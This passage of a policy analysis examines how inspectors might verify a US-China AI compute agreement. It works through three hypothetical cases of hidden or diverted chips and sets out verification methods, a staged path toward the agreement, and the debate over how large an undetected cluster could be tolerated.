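China has as much reason to suspect hidden chips as the United States does, because researchers attribute only about a quarter of the world's untraced chips to China. Many of the rest probably belong to ordinary smaller companies, but a Chinese negotiator could not confirm that from public data.

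### Case 1: 50,000 chips missing from a Malaysian operator

Suppose the agreement is in force and inspectors want to find the 50,000 chips missing from the sites of Megaspeed and its Malaysian unit. Epoch AI estimates that these chips have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. Working together, all of them could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in two and a half hours and one of 10^26 FLOP in ten days.

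Inspectors would first confirm the gap by comparing customs data with a count at the sites. Malaysia and Indonesia would have to release the customs data, and Malaysia would have to let inspectors in. The inspectors would also need records from every company that sold to Megaspeed. McGuire notes that the company reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The exact number of chips diverted was still unknown after Nvidia's Jensen Huang testified to the Senate on 3 December 2026.

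The server makers' records could then identify the missing chips by serial number, if Washington and the companies agreed to release those records. Some chips might turn up in a warehouse or with a lawful buyer. Most of the missing chips seem to be Blackwells, which support Nvidia's identity check, so an honest owner could help prove where they were.

If the trail led to China, the search would depend on Beijing's cooperation. Chinese tax and customs records might identify the buyers, the amnesty might persuade them to declare their chips, and the police could search for the rest. Foreign inspectors could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious building, but the MIRI draft requires both the United States and China to approve each one, so China could veto an inspection on its own territory. Even after approval, China would have 24 hours to open the site. Observers could watch the exits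 during that time, making it hard to remove thousands of servers, but engineers could still erase the drives.

Suppose that all 50,000 chips reached China, owners declared 80% of them and police found half of the rest. The remaining 5,000 chips, equivalent to 11,100 H100s, could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about a day and one of 10^26 in three and a half months. If only 1% of the chips stayed hidden, a 10^24 run would take ten days and a 10^26 run nearly three years. These recovery rates are hypothetical, because no government has tried an amnesty for AI chips. They suggest that a recovery rate high enough to enforce a 10^26 limit could still be too low to enforce a 10^24 limit.

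### Case 2: 36,000 rented chips that China has declared

The cluster of 36,000 B200s that ByteDance rents from Aolani in Malaysia would be much easier to cover. The table assumes that China has declared the cluster.

| Element | What it could detect | Who must consent |
|---|---|---|
| US export licence | A provider serving a large Chinese tenant | The United States, to share the application |
| Provider's invoices | Chips that ByteDance rents but China has not declared | ByteDance and Aolani, in their contract |
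| Location checks | B200s that have left Malaysia or stopped replying | The owner of the chips |
| Site visits | Missing chips or false serial numbers | Malaysia and the site's operator |
| Usage readings | Training on chips declared for inference | Aolani and ByteDance |

The American licence alone might not be enough. If ByteDance said the cluster only recommended videos, the exemption for recommender systems could keep it out of BIS's records. China's declaration and Aolani's invoices would still cover it. During a visit, inspectors could compare the building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, where Baker and colleagues warn that undeclared chips might be hidden.

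If all these parties cooperated, few or no chips would remain hidden. Establishing what the chips were doing would be harder. Suppose ByteDance had declared the whole cluster for inference and secretly used 1% of it, or 360 B200s, for training. Those chips would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 13 days. The electricity bill would look normal, because the chips were expected to be running anyway.

Usage readings might expose the run, but methods that recognise ordinary training well have done much worse on the hardest disguised jobs. Repeating the test every day would not necessarily help, because a disguise that worked one day would probably work the next. To complete 10^26 FLOP in about four months, ByteDance would have to disguise the work of 3,600 chips, a tenth of the cluster. Those chips would have to exchange data constantly, which would give Aolani's engineers more chances to notice.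 A system for rerunning declared work would also help most in this case, because inspectors would know where every chip was.

### Case 3: shell companies in a country outside the agreement

Suppose a Chinese developer uses ten shell companies to rent 7,000 H100s from a provider in a country that has not joined. Each company rents 700 chips, just below the American threshold. If the developer trained on all of them together, it could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 40 hours and one of 10^26 FLOP in five and a half months. At $2 per chip-hour, the larger run would cost about $56 million.

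Sales records could show that the chips had gone to this provider, if the supplier's government shared those records. Satellites could photograph the building without anyone's consent, but they might not identify it, because a cluster of this size would draw roughly 7 to 9 megawatts and Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable only above about 10.

Inspectors would need the provider's help to learn who the tenants were. A provider that wanted more Nvidia chips might agree to identify its customers, but one that had enough could refuse, and its government would have no duty to overrule it. Beijing could look for payments from the developer to the shell companies, but it might miss any from a foreign subsidiary. A bank employee or an engineer might come forward, since the MIRI draft would require members to offer asylum or similar protection to whistleblowers and their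 families.

If bank records exposed seven of the ten shell companies and the provider cut them off, the other three would still have 2,100 H100s. These could complete 10^24 FLOP in less than six days but would need about 18 months for 10^26. If the provider refused to cooperate, all 7,000 chips would stay available. The two powers could stop the country from buying more, but that would not affect a run already under way.

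Identifying who was responsible would also be difficult. Washington could not tell from outside whether the customer was Chinese, local or American, and Beijing might not know either. In the first two cases, inspectors would at least have a government to question.

### What could start first?

Some of the work could begin within months. Governments could ask server makers to keep their sales records, compare customs data and begin talks with Malaysia and other host countries. China and the United States could each declare its largest sites, which the other probably knows about already. Companies in both countries could write new rental contracts to allow the release of invoices. Owners of Blackwell chips could install Nvidia's monitoring software, though American policymakers are still debating whether location checks are practical and worth the cost (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*).

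Inspections, an amnesty and limits on the use of declarations would take longer because they would need agreements or new laws. Monitoring inside the chips would probably take longest. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for mechanisms that could withstand a capable government, with less secure versions possible in months. They know of no significant progress since the estimate was published in 2024. Fitting the mechanisms to existing chips might take one to two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

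Appendix C of the MIRI draft describes how governments might build up to the full agreement. Scher and colleagues present this as one possible path and give no dates for its stages.

1. The two leaders would make a joint declaration on responsible AI and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries would start tracking chips and make limited declarations.
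2. They would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware and the location and capacity of the data centres. They would also announce very large training runs in advance.
3. They would negotiate the limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The full agreement would take effect.

In September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel, which belong somewhere in the first two stages. But neither government has promised the declarations or reports.

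This path would build trust while requiring little of either government, but nothing would limit training until the fourth stage. Owners would have years to hide chips, and smugglers could keep adding to the stock. Suppliers should therefore start recording new chips during the first stage, because every month of delay adds chips that inspectors must find later. The amnesty should come before the second-stage reports, because without it a Chinese developer that had trained a model on smuggled B200s could not describe its hardware honestly. Appendix C brings in other governments gradually, but the host countries should join by the second stage, because two of the three cases above depend on records or access in Malaysia.

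### Is the remaining gap tolerable?

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. They think governments could verify rules on AI in data centres after a few years of serious effort.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more sceptical, mainly because they ask about chips outside the known data centres. They think inspectors could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tried to hide them, but could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 if someone did. Their very rough upper bound for the largest hidden cluster is about a million chips, which is how many they think would remain untraced after researchers had identified the owners they could.

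These two views are compatible, because a government could know exactly what every declared chip was doing and still miss a secret building. Whether that building would ruin the agreement depends first on the training limit. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that set a limit: one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The table adds 10^26 for comparison.

| Training limit | Time for a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents | Time for 100,000 |
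|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 days | 3 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 116 days | 12 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 3.2 years | 116 days |

A hidden site with 10,000 chips would therefore be a serious problem under the strictest proposal and a fairly small one under the loosest. Experts still disagree about which limit would be safe.

There is also little evidence on how small a site inspectors could find. The 10,000 figure relies on one computer program that looked for data centres in satellite images. In its sample, the program recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed four sites, all between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may do better, but owners could make a site much harder to find by trying to conceal it. Scher and Thiergart would therefore build verification around tracking chips instead of looking for data centres, though that would help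 little with the chips already missing.

Another disagreement is about how the other side could respond to a secret run. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that an agreement holds only while each country has time to answer a secret advance by the other. If a run took a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents nearly four months, a country with a million at declared sites could repeat it in little over a day. This makes a small hidden stock more tolerable if governments mainly fear falling behind a rival. By Tavenner's comparison, the chips estimated to have been smuggled in 2024 and 2025 would equip only one or two leading supercomputers.

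That reply does not help if the danger is the new model itself, as Scher and colleagues believe, because a second superintelligence would not make anyone safer.

Hidden chips would also become more dangerous during a long pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* discusses Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. A hidden cluster of 6,400 H100s, enough for 10^26 FLOP in six months, could reach 10^27 over the five years. Inspectors would need to be confident of finding it well before the pause ends.

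Political will is a separate reason for doubt. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they acknowledge that governments lack the will to do so. Daley points out that governments themselves decide how much verification is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven, and neither number was based on seismology alone. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

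AI negotiators could face the same argument about hidden chips. If China withheld serial numbers to protect the owners of smuggled chips, American opponents of the agreement could say the declaration was impossible to check. Washington might then demand more access, and Beijing would have more reason to suspect spying. Daley recommends that experts from both countries test the methods together before negotiators fix their positions, and that they publish how much uncertainty remains. The tests would have to measure speed as well as accuracy, because inspectors would be too late if they discovered a forbidden run after the developer had copied the model.
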